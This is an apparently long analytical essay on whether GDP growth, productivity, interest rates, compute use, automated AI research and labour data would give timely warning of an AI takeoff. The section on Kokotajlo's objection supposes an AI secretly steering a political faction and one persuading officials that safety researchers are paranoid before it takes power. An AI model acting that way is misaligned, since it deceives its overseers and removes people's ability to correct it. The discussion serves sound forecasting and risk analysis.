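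The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and later raised it to 4.3%. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new data on producer prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Part of the apparent boom therefore came from a revised deflator.

Revisions of 0.9 percentage points aren't unusual. Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, found that about 13% of quarters since 1965 had a revision at least that large. Another estimate is due on December 23. But the revision is larger than most of the estimated quarterly contributions from AI, so anyone looking for AI's effect in a single quarter's growth could easily mistake a revision for a real change.

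Productivity figures are just as erratic. Output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 0.3% in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026) and 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to the third quarter, it rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The third-quarter figure came out before the revision to GDP, which should raise the yearly increase by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

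Annual figures are steadier. The table uses two Bureau of Labor Statistics series, both named *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), one for labour productivity and one for TFP.

| Annual growth | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Labour productivity has grown faster than it did from 2005 to 2015, when it rose 1.3% a year, but mostly slower than the 2.8% a year of the computer boom before that. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed as AI spread. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output grew 2.6% in 2025 while the combined inputs of capital and labour grew 1.7%, which leaves TFP growth of about 0.9%. More than half of that year's growth in output per hour came from sources other than TFP, such as extra equipment and more skilled workers.

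Some of the productivity improvement since 2023 probably has nothing to do with AI. An Economist article, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten each produce $50. If two of the ten leave, average output per hour rises by about 1%, even though none of the remaining workers produces more.

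Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, gives a different reason. According to Axios, he found that companies were getting more from equipment they already had, for example by running factories longer and filling more hotel rooms. He also found that industries with high AI use were already improving faster than others before the pandemic.

### Why productivity hasn't risen more

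Experiments consistently find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. Economists have several explanations for why the national figures don't show a similar gain, and each makes different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Firms have been slow to use AI | Productivity rises first where people use AI for the most hours |
| Firms are still reorganizing around AI (the J-curve) | Heavy users spend a lot on reorganizing now and show measured gains later |
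| The true effect is small | Heavy users never pull far ahead |
| Statisticians are missing the gains | Direct counts of work done rise faster than official output |

Slow adoption is plausible even though many people use AI. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 37% of American workers were using generative AI in August 2025, and The Nightly gives a later estimate of 41% for use at work. But many of them use it only a little. If 41% of workers used AI for a tenth of their hours and got 20% more done in those hours, national output would rise by

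0.41 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.8%

Spread over three years, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be almost impossible to detect in the productivity figures. Soto and colleagues add that speeding up a task doesn't always make a firm more productive. A programmer who writes code 10% faster may just wait longer for a review.

The productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, is more optimistic. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million a year. It assigns five of them to clean up data, retrain colleagues and redesign jobs around AI. Measured output falls to $9.5 million because statisticians don't count the improved organization as output. Three years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and the firm produces $10.8 million. Measured productivity therefore traces a J over time, falling by 5% and then rising sharply. Part of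 that rise is the return on the earlier reorganization.

Two effects pull in opposite directions:

hidden TFP growth = (unmeasured investment as a share of output × its growth) − (unmeasured capital's share of income × its growth)

If unmeasured investment in AI is 1% of output and grows by 50% in a year, official figures miss 0.5 percentage points of growth. If the stock of unmeasured capital earns 0.5% of income and grows by 40%, it wrongly adds 0.2 points to official total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Together, these effects make official TFP growth 0.3 points too low. Once the investment stops growing, the first effect disappears and official figures overstate TFP growth.

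The J-curve could be making measured productivity growth too low now, but probably not by enough to hide a boom. When Byrne and colleagues counted staff training and reorganization as investment, their estimate of productivity growth from 1995 to 2004 rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth in today's economy, unmeasured investment would have to be about $600 billion a year and growing by half annually. That is nearly as much as Apollo expected the largest data-centre owners to spend in total. The theory is also hard to disprove early on, because disappointing productivity is consistent with both the J-curve and a technology that doesn't work.

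Comparisons between industries give some support to the view that AI's effect has been small so far. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher. This correlation doesn't show that AI caused the faster growth. When the same study compared each industry's contribution to national productivity growth with its contribution in the 2010s, adoption explained less than 3% of the variation. Soto and colleagues also found that the gap between industries more and less exposed to AI had been fairly steady over time, whereas it should have widened if AI were already transforming the exposed industries.

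Mismeasurement is the explanation for weak business productivity most closely related to the problem of free AI. But household use of free AI can explain little of that weakness, because it adds neither output nor hours to the business sector.

Poor deflators are a more serious possibility. If AI lets bookkeepers charge 20% less for the same accounts and the price index misses the reduction, statisticians will record a 20% fall in output even though the amount of bookkeeping hasn't changed. The revision to software prices shows that a single price series can affect national growth. But no one has shown that errors of this kind have grown fast enough since 2023 to hide a large acceleration. Counting the accounts prepared, claims processed or calls resolved in a few industries would test this directly.

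For the period up to 2025, shallow use and small effects fit the evidence best, but they are hard to tell apart because a tool that people rarely use can't have a large effect. The jump in Anthropic's revenue should help distinguish them. If much of it came from businesses, some of them began using AI far more intensively in 2026, a year for which no official TFP figures exist yet. If slow adoption was the main obstacle, measured productivity at those firms should start to grow faster than at similar firms that spend little on AI. If it doesn't, then either the firms are still reorganizing, AI adds less than they are paying for, or the gains are missing from the data.

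## Whether GDP growth would warn of an AI takeoff in time

Writers on AI risk argued for years about whether takeoff would be fast or slow without agreeing on what would count as either. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. But the research group AI Impacts points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous. Some forecasters therefore turned to economic growth as a measure.

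### Definitions based on growth

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts that growth rate at roughly 20% to 30% a year. The tenfold figure comes from the industrial revolution, when world growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. The foundation wanted to estimate when such AI would arrive to help it divide its money between AI risk and other causes.

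Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that everyone uses the software wherever it would be profitable. AI that could speed up growth tenfold would therefore qualify even if most firms were slow to adopt it and GDP hardly changed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the current rate, output takes 23 years to double. He expects a slow takeoff because developers can usually build a worse version of something first, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI should still have large economic effects.

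Erdil and a fellow AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, set a similar threshold in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They call growth explosive if world output in one year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare with the previous peak so that a rebound from a war or pandemic doesn't count.

These definitions have advantages over test scores. Governments publish GDP for everyone, while AI developers choose which scores to release and can raise them by training models on leaked questions. Developers have no similar way to make farms, hospitals and builders produce 20% more. Growth that fast would also require AI to change much of the economy, so success in one narrow field wouldn't be enough.

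A warning based on official GDP figures would be of little use if people didn't believe them, and even figures that are hard to fake can lose the public's trust. On November 26, 2026, the day after BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, President Trump alleged that the change was deliberate and demanded an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). BEA attributed the change to updated estimates of investment and consumer spending.

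### Kokotajlo's objection

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that GDP growth could accelerate too late to serve as a warning. He thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could happen well before any visible disaster, for instance when a developer deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it.

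Faster growth would lag behind the AI capabilities that caused it. The point of no return would also result from better AI, but perhaps from different capabilities and after a different delay. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

He gives several reasons why growth might come second. Before AI can speed up the whole economy, it has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, test them and build factories. But one very capable AI could secretly guide a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Wars can also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

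An AI with harmful goals might not need to seize power if it could convince officials that the few researchers warning about it were too paranoid. After that, it could take its time.

Other routes don't require AI to have goals of its own. Rival powers could keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, or persuasive AI could leave people too misinformed to govern the technology. Research tools could also improve so fast that by the time one generation raised world growth above 3% a year, developers would have built several better ones, including a dangerous one.

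Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come either before growth accelerates or years afterward, and that growth would be an unreliable guide in both cases.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Anyone who had waited for growth to accelerate before resisting European power would have acted far too late.

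Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, which he used as a rough guide to its economy, grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the earlier rate was fast by historical standards. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his case less than he had thought, and that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better signal than world GDP.

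The concession was fair, but these growth rates are modern reconstructions averaged over centuries. They show that growth had accelerated before 1700, not that anyone alive then could have noticed.

### When growth gives the wrong speed

Kokotajlo also thinks growth is a poor measure of takeoff speed. He considers a takeoff slow if people have a chance to prepare. In a slow takeoff, they see small failures before large ones and worry about the risk, several projects build different kinds of AI, and the world is visibly changing. He describes two futures in which Christiano's definition gives the opposite answer from his.

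| | People have time to prepare | People have little time |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Profitable AI and many small failures alarm the public, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy | A government and a technology company pool their computers and build one human-level AI, which costs $10,000 per hour of thought |
| Point of no return | Before growth accelerates | Soon after they build the AI |
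| World growth | Jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30% | Rises gradually, because the AI is expensive and restricted |
| Takeoff by Christiano's definition | Fast | Slow |

The right-hand case is more worrying for anyone who relies on GDP, because growth would still look manageable after people had lost control.

One objection the essay answers is that any indicator will be imperfect, and GDP is at least precise. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague measure of the right thing, and he expects forecasters to find better indicators, such as the market value of AI companies.

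A better objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than ways to cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, before growth accelerated. By then, he thinks, it could easily have automated enough of them to make a point of no return possible.

Whether GDP growth would give warning in time depends on the order in which AI acquires abilities. If a takeover needed three particular abilities, and AI acquired abilities in random order, there would be only about a 3% chance that it had all three when it had 30% of all abilities (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). There may be many routes to a takeover, which would raise the chance. The order also isn't random. AI learned to write code and persuasive text long before it could lay bricks, and bricklaying matters more to GDP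 than to a takeover.

Kokotajlo later said that he stood by the essay, but Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano thought firms could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation of AI could affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. In a later discussion, however, he looked to AI revenue for earlier evidence. Although he had based his definition of takeoff on GDP, he thought AI would have a large effect on total output only fairly close to explosive growth.

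Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, thinks growth might give no warning. He has described a future in which the economy grows 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* remarks that the GDP framing would probably still work if someone could put a dollar value on whatever AIs built for themselves after wiping out humanity.

The definition can also fail in a less dramatic way. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a world in which governments keep AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine. People could then have very powerful AI tools, and use them for safety research, without getting much richer.

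In his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered a growth-based measure, such as the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Because AI might improve explosively with little or delayed effect on GDP, he instead used the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. A useful warning would have to come within that time.

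### Release dates and revisions

BEA normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) came out on October 29, and the second estimate followed on November 25. If AI had begun to speed up the economy in early July, the first official sign would have come almost four months later.

The delay can be longer. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 pushed the first estimate for that year's third quarter from October 30 to December 23, when BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) put growth at 4.3%. Gross domestic income, the income-side counterpart of GDP, grew only 2.4% that quarter, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Whether the economy seemed to be booming or growing at an ordinary rate therefore depended on which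 measure people trusted.

The running estimate of GDP for the next quarter gave a false alarm. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson saw signs of an AI-driven revival in productivity (Fortune, 2026), based partly on an estimate that GDP had grown at a rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The official figures were much lower.

| Estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 | Annualized rate |
|---|---|
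| Running estimate before the official release | 3.7% |
| First official estimate, February 20 | 1.4% |
| Second estimate, March 13 | 0.7% |
| Third estimate | 0.5% |
| After the annual revision | 0.2% |

Brynjolfsson cautioned that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm a trend. The number needed depends on how large the change is and how much growth normally varies.

### How many quarters an alarm needs

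Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter even when the underlying trend doesn't change. From the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, annualized US growth was roughly 0.1%, 4.0%, 4.4%, 0.2%, 2.0%, 2.2% and 4.3%. The 4.4% figure predates the annual revision. The standard deviation of these rates, a measure of their typical distance from the average, is about 1.8 percentage points. For 2025 alone, it is about 2.5 points using the older figures in Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter*.

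Averaging over several quarters reduces this noise. If σ is the standard deviation, the average of *n* quarters has a typical error of σ ÷ √n. To detect a lasting rise of δ points in trend growth, we can wait until the rise is *z* times as large as that error:

n = (z × σ ÷ δ)²

If *z* is 2, a common choice, and σ is 2 points, a one-point rise takes (2 × 2 ÷ 1)² = 16 quarters to detect. The table gives the wait for different values of σ, rounded up to whole quarters.

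| Rise in measured growth | σ = 1.8 | σ = 2 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 52 quarters | 64 quarters | 100 quarters |
| 1 point | 13 | 16 | 25 |
| 2 points | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, the wait becomes four times as long if GDP leaves out half of the rise in growth. Suppose AI raises true growth by two percentage points, but half of that gain comes from free products that GDP doesn't count. Measured growth then rises by one point, and with σ at 2 the wait goes from one year to four, which is longer than Davidson's best guess for the whole takeoff.

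These waits are optimistic. After 16 quarters, random variation would still leave average growth below the threshold about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to about 84% would take 36 quarters, or nine years. The formula also assumes that we know the old trend exactly and that one quarter's surprise doesn't carry over into the next. The seven quarters used to estimate the lowest σ didn't include a recession.

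A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones. With *z* at 2, an ordinary quarter has about a 2% chance of triggering a false alarm. Over ten years of quarterly checks, the chance of at least one is about 60%. Raising *z* to 3 cuts the ten-year chance to about 5% but more than doubles every wait in the table.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses a more sophisticated version of this test. It simulates how growth might have varied if the earlier pattern had continued, then compares the simulations with average growth over the latest year. Growth above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and growth above the 95th as strong evidence. If nothing had changed, an indicator would pass the lower threshold about a fifth of the time. Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP has stayed within the normal range.

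### How large a rise to expect

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, statisticians could detect a 30-point rise within the first quarter but would need 400 years to detect a 0.1-point rise.

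Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected US growth of 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 3.7%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically assume about 2%. A rise of 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points above that would take six to ten quarters to detect.

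The median economist also gave growth in the same scenario a 10% chance of falling below 1.2% and a 10% chance of exceeding 5.5%. Growth of 2% would therefore be weak evidence that AI was still far from surpassing people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how quickly AI would improve.

### If AI's contribution keeps growing

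A takeoff would more likely build up over time than cause a sudden, permanent rise in trend growth, though a sudden rise is easy to analyse. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* discusses a case in which AI output triples every year and AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output starts at 100 and grows 2% a year, while AI output starts at 1.

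| Year | Human output | AI output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 102 | 3 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 104 | 9 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 106 | 27 | 18% |
| 4 | 108 | 81 | 42% |
| 5 | 110 | 243 | 87% |
| 6 | 113 | 729 | 138% |

This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, since output more than triples between years 1 and 5, before the first calendar year in which it doubles. But growth in year 0 would look normal, so the 2.2% growth that the United States recorded over the four quarters to September 2026 is compatible with a slow takeoff that becomes obvious within a few years.

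GDP growth works fairly well as a warning here. With σ at 2, growth over a full year has to be about two percentage points above trend to stand out, and it reaches that level at the end of year 1. BEA would publish the figure a month later, about three years before AI produced as much as people do.

Free products are also less of a problem in this case. AI output that triples every year doubles in about eight months, so if half of it were missing from GDP, the measured contribution would reach any given level about eight months later. Even if 90% were missing, the delay would be about two years. AI output that isn't for sale at all until late in the takeoff would be a more serious problem for GDP.

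### False alarms and missed alarms

An investment boom can raise GDP growth without AI transforming anything. Suppose spending on American-made data centres rises from $300 billion to $600 billion in a year, in a $30 trillion economy. That adds one percentage point to growth. If spending then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year, even though construction continues at the same pace. To keep growth one point higher for four years, spending would have to rise by about another $300 billion each year.

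A long enough investment boom could therefore pass the statistical test. The formula detects a rise in growth but doesn't identify its cause. A better sign of transformation would be growth that stayed high after investment levelled off.

Some economists prefer "core GDP", which covers household consumption and private fixed investment and leaves out volatile items such as inventories and trade. Chinn reports that it grew at an annualized rate of 5.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Core GDP is normally a steadier guide to demand than GDP, but it makes false AI alarms more likely. If a company buys a $3 million server from Mexico, core GDP rises by $3 million, but GDP doesn't change.

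GDP growth could also fail to give warning, because AI could become dangerous while developers kept it in-house, regulators restricted it or households used it free. In Trammell's models, measured growth could stay modest even if AI made people much better off, because new products would change the weights used to calculate GDP growth. Collecting more data for the same GDP series wouldn't fix these problems.

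Even a perfect measure of output would not warn of a very fast takeoff in time. Davidson gives about a 10% chance that AI goes from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than four months. If such a takeoff began on the first day of a quarter, it could be over before BEA published its first estimate of that quarter's growth.

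## Other economic indicators that could give a warning

Interest rates are an appealing alternative to GDP if a takeoff might last only months, because bond prices respond to news within minutes and aren't revised later. Warnings could also come from how much computing AI developers use, how much of their research they automate, how much AI costs compared with a worker, or the jobs and pay of people whose work AI can do.

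### Interest rates

A real interest rate is what lenders earn after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real rates should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect everyone to be dead have none. With less money on offer, borrowers have to pay more for it. In a standard simplified form,

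real interest rate = ρ + (γ × g) + d

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and *d* is the yearly chance of extinction. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 30% a year, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, would raise it to 31%. If expected growth stayed at 2%, a 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 13%.

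Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Faster growth would raise future profits, but also the interest rate investors use to discount them.

Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to come before faster growth. But the American data run only from 1999 to 2022, so they provide at most four annual measurements of growth over the following 20 years, and the periods measured mostly overlap. A larger data set, built from inflation forecasts for 89 countries, gave similar results. None of these countries went on to grow 30% a year, so the argument about transformative AI still rests mainly on theory.

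In March 2026, Basil Halperin put the 30-year US real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He concludes in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that investors aren't predicting 30% growth with much confidence. He adds that a rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect from interest rates.

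The words "with much confidence" matter. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a bond payment could be worthless to someone who is dead by then, or who already has everything. If investors think there is a probability *p* of one or the other before the bond matures in *T* years, they will pay only 1 − *p* of the usual price. The yearly yield then rises by

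−ln(1 − p) ÷ T

| Chance of extinction or limitless wealth | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Investors could therefore believe in a one in ten chance of upheaval within 30 years with hardly any effect on the 30-year yield. Today's rates are good evidence that investors aren't certain a takeoff will happen, but not that they have ruled one out. Investors could also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument as a blog post, they wrote that rates were low either because transformative AI was probably decades away or because markets were badly underestimating it.

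Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, apparently for reasons other than AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found that these estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around major AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and the rest remains unexplained. There is therefore no good evidence that the rise was a sign of approaching AI.

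Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the dates of 30 model releases from four leading developers. The drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for weeks. They fell mostly after releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made extreme outcomes less likely. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to do either.

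Another possible explanation is that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. Or AI may enrich people who own shares and impoverish the more cautious households that hold bonds, who would then save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. But in Maresca's earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to build up wealth because it will determine how much AI labour they control, and interest rates rise well before the AI arrives.

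The pattern may not hold for all AI. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When those releases were included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Free products could also keep interest rates from rising ahead of transformative AI. Interest rates depend on how much people will value an extra dollar later. If a family gets a free AI tutor but its budget and other wants don't change, next year's dollar is worth as much to it as before, so it has no reason to save less. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), the economist Nicholas Decker argues that rates could even fall. If AI leads to desirable new things to buy, a future dollar could be worth more than a dollar today, and people would save more.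 Only the extinction half of the argument is unaffected by what AI products cost.

### Computing and electricity

Developers have to run computers before they have a model to sell or give away, so computing use tends to rise before capability does, and it can be observed whatever users pay. Electricity use is the easiest part for an outsider to observe, but it misses much of the growth. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2025 the electricity bill for American AI roughly doubled, computing tripled, and AI output adjusted for quality rose about 24-fold. A large advance in algorithms might not show up in electricity use at all.

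Trammell suggests tracking energy use to measure how fast civilisation is using up the resources available to it. That makes sense for a distant future full of robots, but it is less useful for a government that wants to know whether a developer has just trained something dangerous.

Electricity use can miss important changes in AI development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training and research fell 59% the following week. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. Electricity use would therefore have barely changed, although the company had just decided that its model might be too dangerous to handle as before.

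Investment data could give a false alarm, most obviously if firms overbuild. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Investment on that scale is good evidence of what those firms believe, but they could be wrong, or they could be right about profits without causing a takeoff. Halperin thinks a boom like that of the late 1990s is quite plausible, with AI companies growing fast but economic growth nowhere close to 30%.

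### AI that does AI research

Measuring how much AI contributes to making better AI is a more direct approach. OpenAI's September report found that by mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had done less work than the humans. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its office hours.

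Hours of agent work are a poor measure of results, since an agent can spend many hours on a bad idea. A second report under the same title, which OpenAI published in November, gives a better measure. It estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users.

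Of the indicators here, this one is closest to the event people worry about, and the price of chatbots doesn't affect it. It could still mislead. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise because they have learned what agents are good at, or stall because they have started delegating harder work. In the September report, an AI system judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

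Finishing tasks faster also doesn't guarantee faster progress. OpenAI expects the work that agents can't do and the supply of computing to become the main limits on progress. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did in August.

GDP would record very little of such an acceleration. By November, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If 2,000 researchers each used that much for 250 days a year, the bill would be $1.2 billion, or 0.004% of US GDP. Even that could be too high, because the accounts would value the work at OpenAI's own cost, not at list prices. If the agents then became good enough to make ten years of normal progress in one year with the same chips and staff, recorded investment would be the same as in an ordinary year. The extra progress would add to GDP only when someone sold the resulting models or used them to make something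 else for sale.

### The cost of AI against a worker's wage

Firms have a reason to replace workers once AI does the same job for less. The comparison should therefore give some warning before jobs disappear, but the price of tokens is the wrong thing to compare with a wage. Suppose a task takes a worker three hours at $100 an hour. An AI attempt costs $20, the worker spends half an hour checking it, and if it has failed the worker does the whole task by hand. The average cost is

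$20 + $50 + (chance of failure × $300)

At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, the average cost is $301, so the AI saves nothing. At October's rate of 46%, the average cost is $232, and making the AI free would save only another $20. Reliability matters much more than price here, so an index of token prices would not show when using AI became worthwhile.

AI prices could also give a warning if they stopped falling or even rose, which Korinek and McKelvey think might happen once AI competes with workers. But prices could also level off because chips had become scarce, and Korinek and McKelvey mention that computing is getting more expensive. Zhu's price index was flat in the first seven months of 2026, which fits either explanation. The warning could also fail to appear, because competition could keep prices low long after AI had begun to replace people.

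The comparison with wages has to use what the service costs to provide. Using the price that users pay would hide this signal completely for free services, since zero is below every wage.

### Hiring and pay

If a free chatbot replaces a tax preparer, the preparer's job disappears from payroll statistics even though the chatbot has no price. Employment data are therefore more likely than GDP to reflect the effects of free products, at least where AI replaces paid work.

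*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. The number had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from firms not hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the whole economy it had barely changed.

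The 1.5 million gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. Almost half of it disappears if white-collar jobs would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have replaced anyone with it. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap. The drop in entry-level postings is better evidence because it is measured in industries that use AI heavily and compared with the wider economy.

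Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, also looked at pay in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people do with Claude to identify the occupations that use AI most, then compared them with other occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth in the high-use occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but employment showed no detectable effect. The decline was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, while top earners showed no significant change. This pattern is strange for a technology that mostly does office work, which makes some other cause more likely.

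These two studies disagree about whether AI has reduced employment, pay or neither, so it is too early to treat either as a warning. Job figures also lag behind AI's progress, because they change only after firms have noticed that AI works, reorganised around it and left posts empty. AI used only inside a developer's laboratory would not affect jobs elsewhere, so job figures could miss it.

### Labour's share of income

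If machines replaced workers throughout the economy, wages should shrink as a share of total income. Korinek and McKelvey worry about this because rich countries raise much of their tax revenue from wages. The effects economists have estimated so far are too small to see in that share. Edlich and Slok put the lost pay at $28 billion a year, about 0.1% of US GDP.

Free products would hide part of this signal. Suppose total income is $10,000, workers earn $6,000 of it, and AI replaces a tax preparer who earned $100 and doesn't find other work.

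| | Wages | Total income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6,000 | $10,000 | 60.0% |
| A company sells the AI's work for $100 and keeps it as profit | $5,900 | $10,000 | 59.0% |
| The AI is free | $5,900 | $9,900 | 59.6% |

The preparer is unemployed whether or not the AI is free, but labor's share of income falls less than half as far when it is free, because income shrinks along with wages.

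Labour's share of income could also stay high until very late in a takeoff, because essential tasks that still needed people would take a growing share of spending and income. It would collapse only when AI learned to do those tasks too. The share could just as easily give a false alarm, since it also falls when companies gain the power to charge more. It was falling in the years after 2004 that Syverson studied, long before people used chatbots at work.

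### Thresholds and triggers

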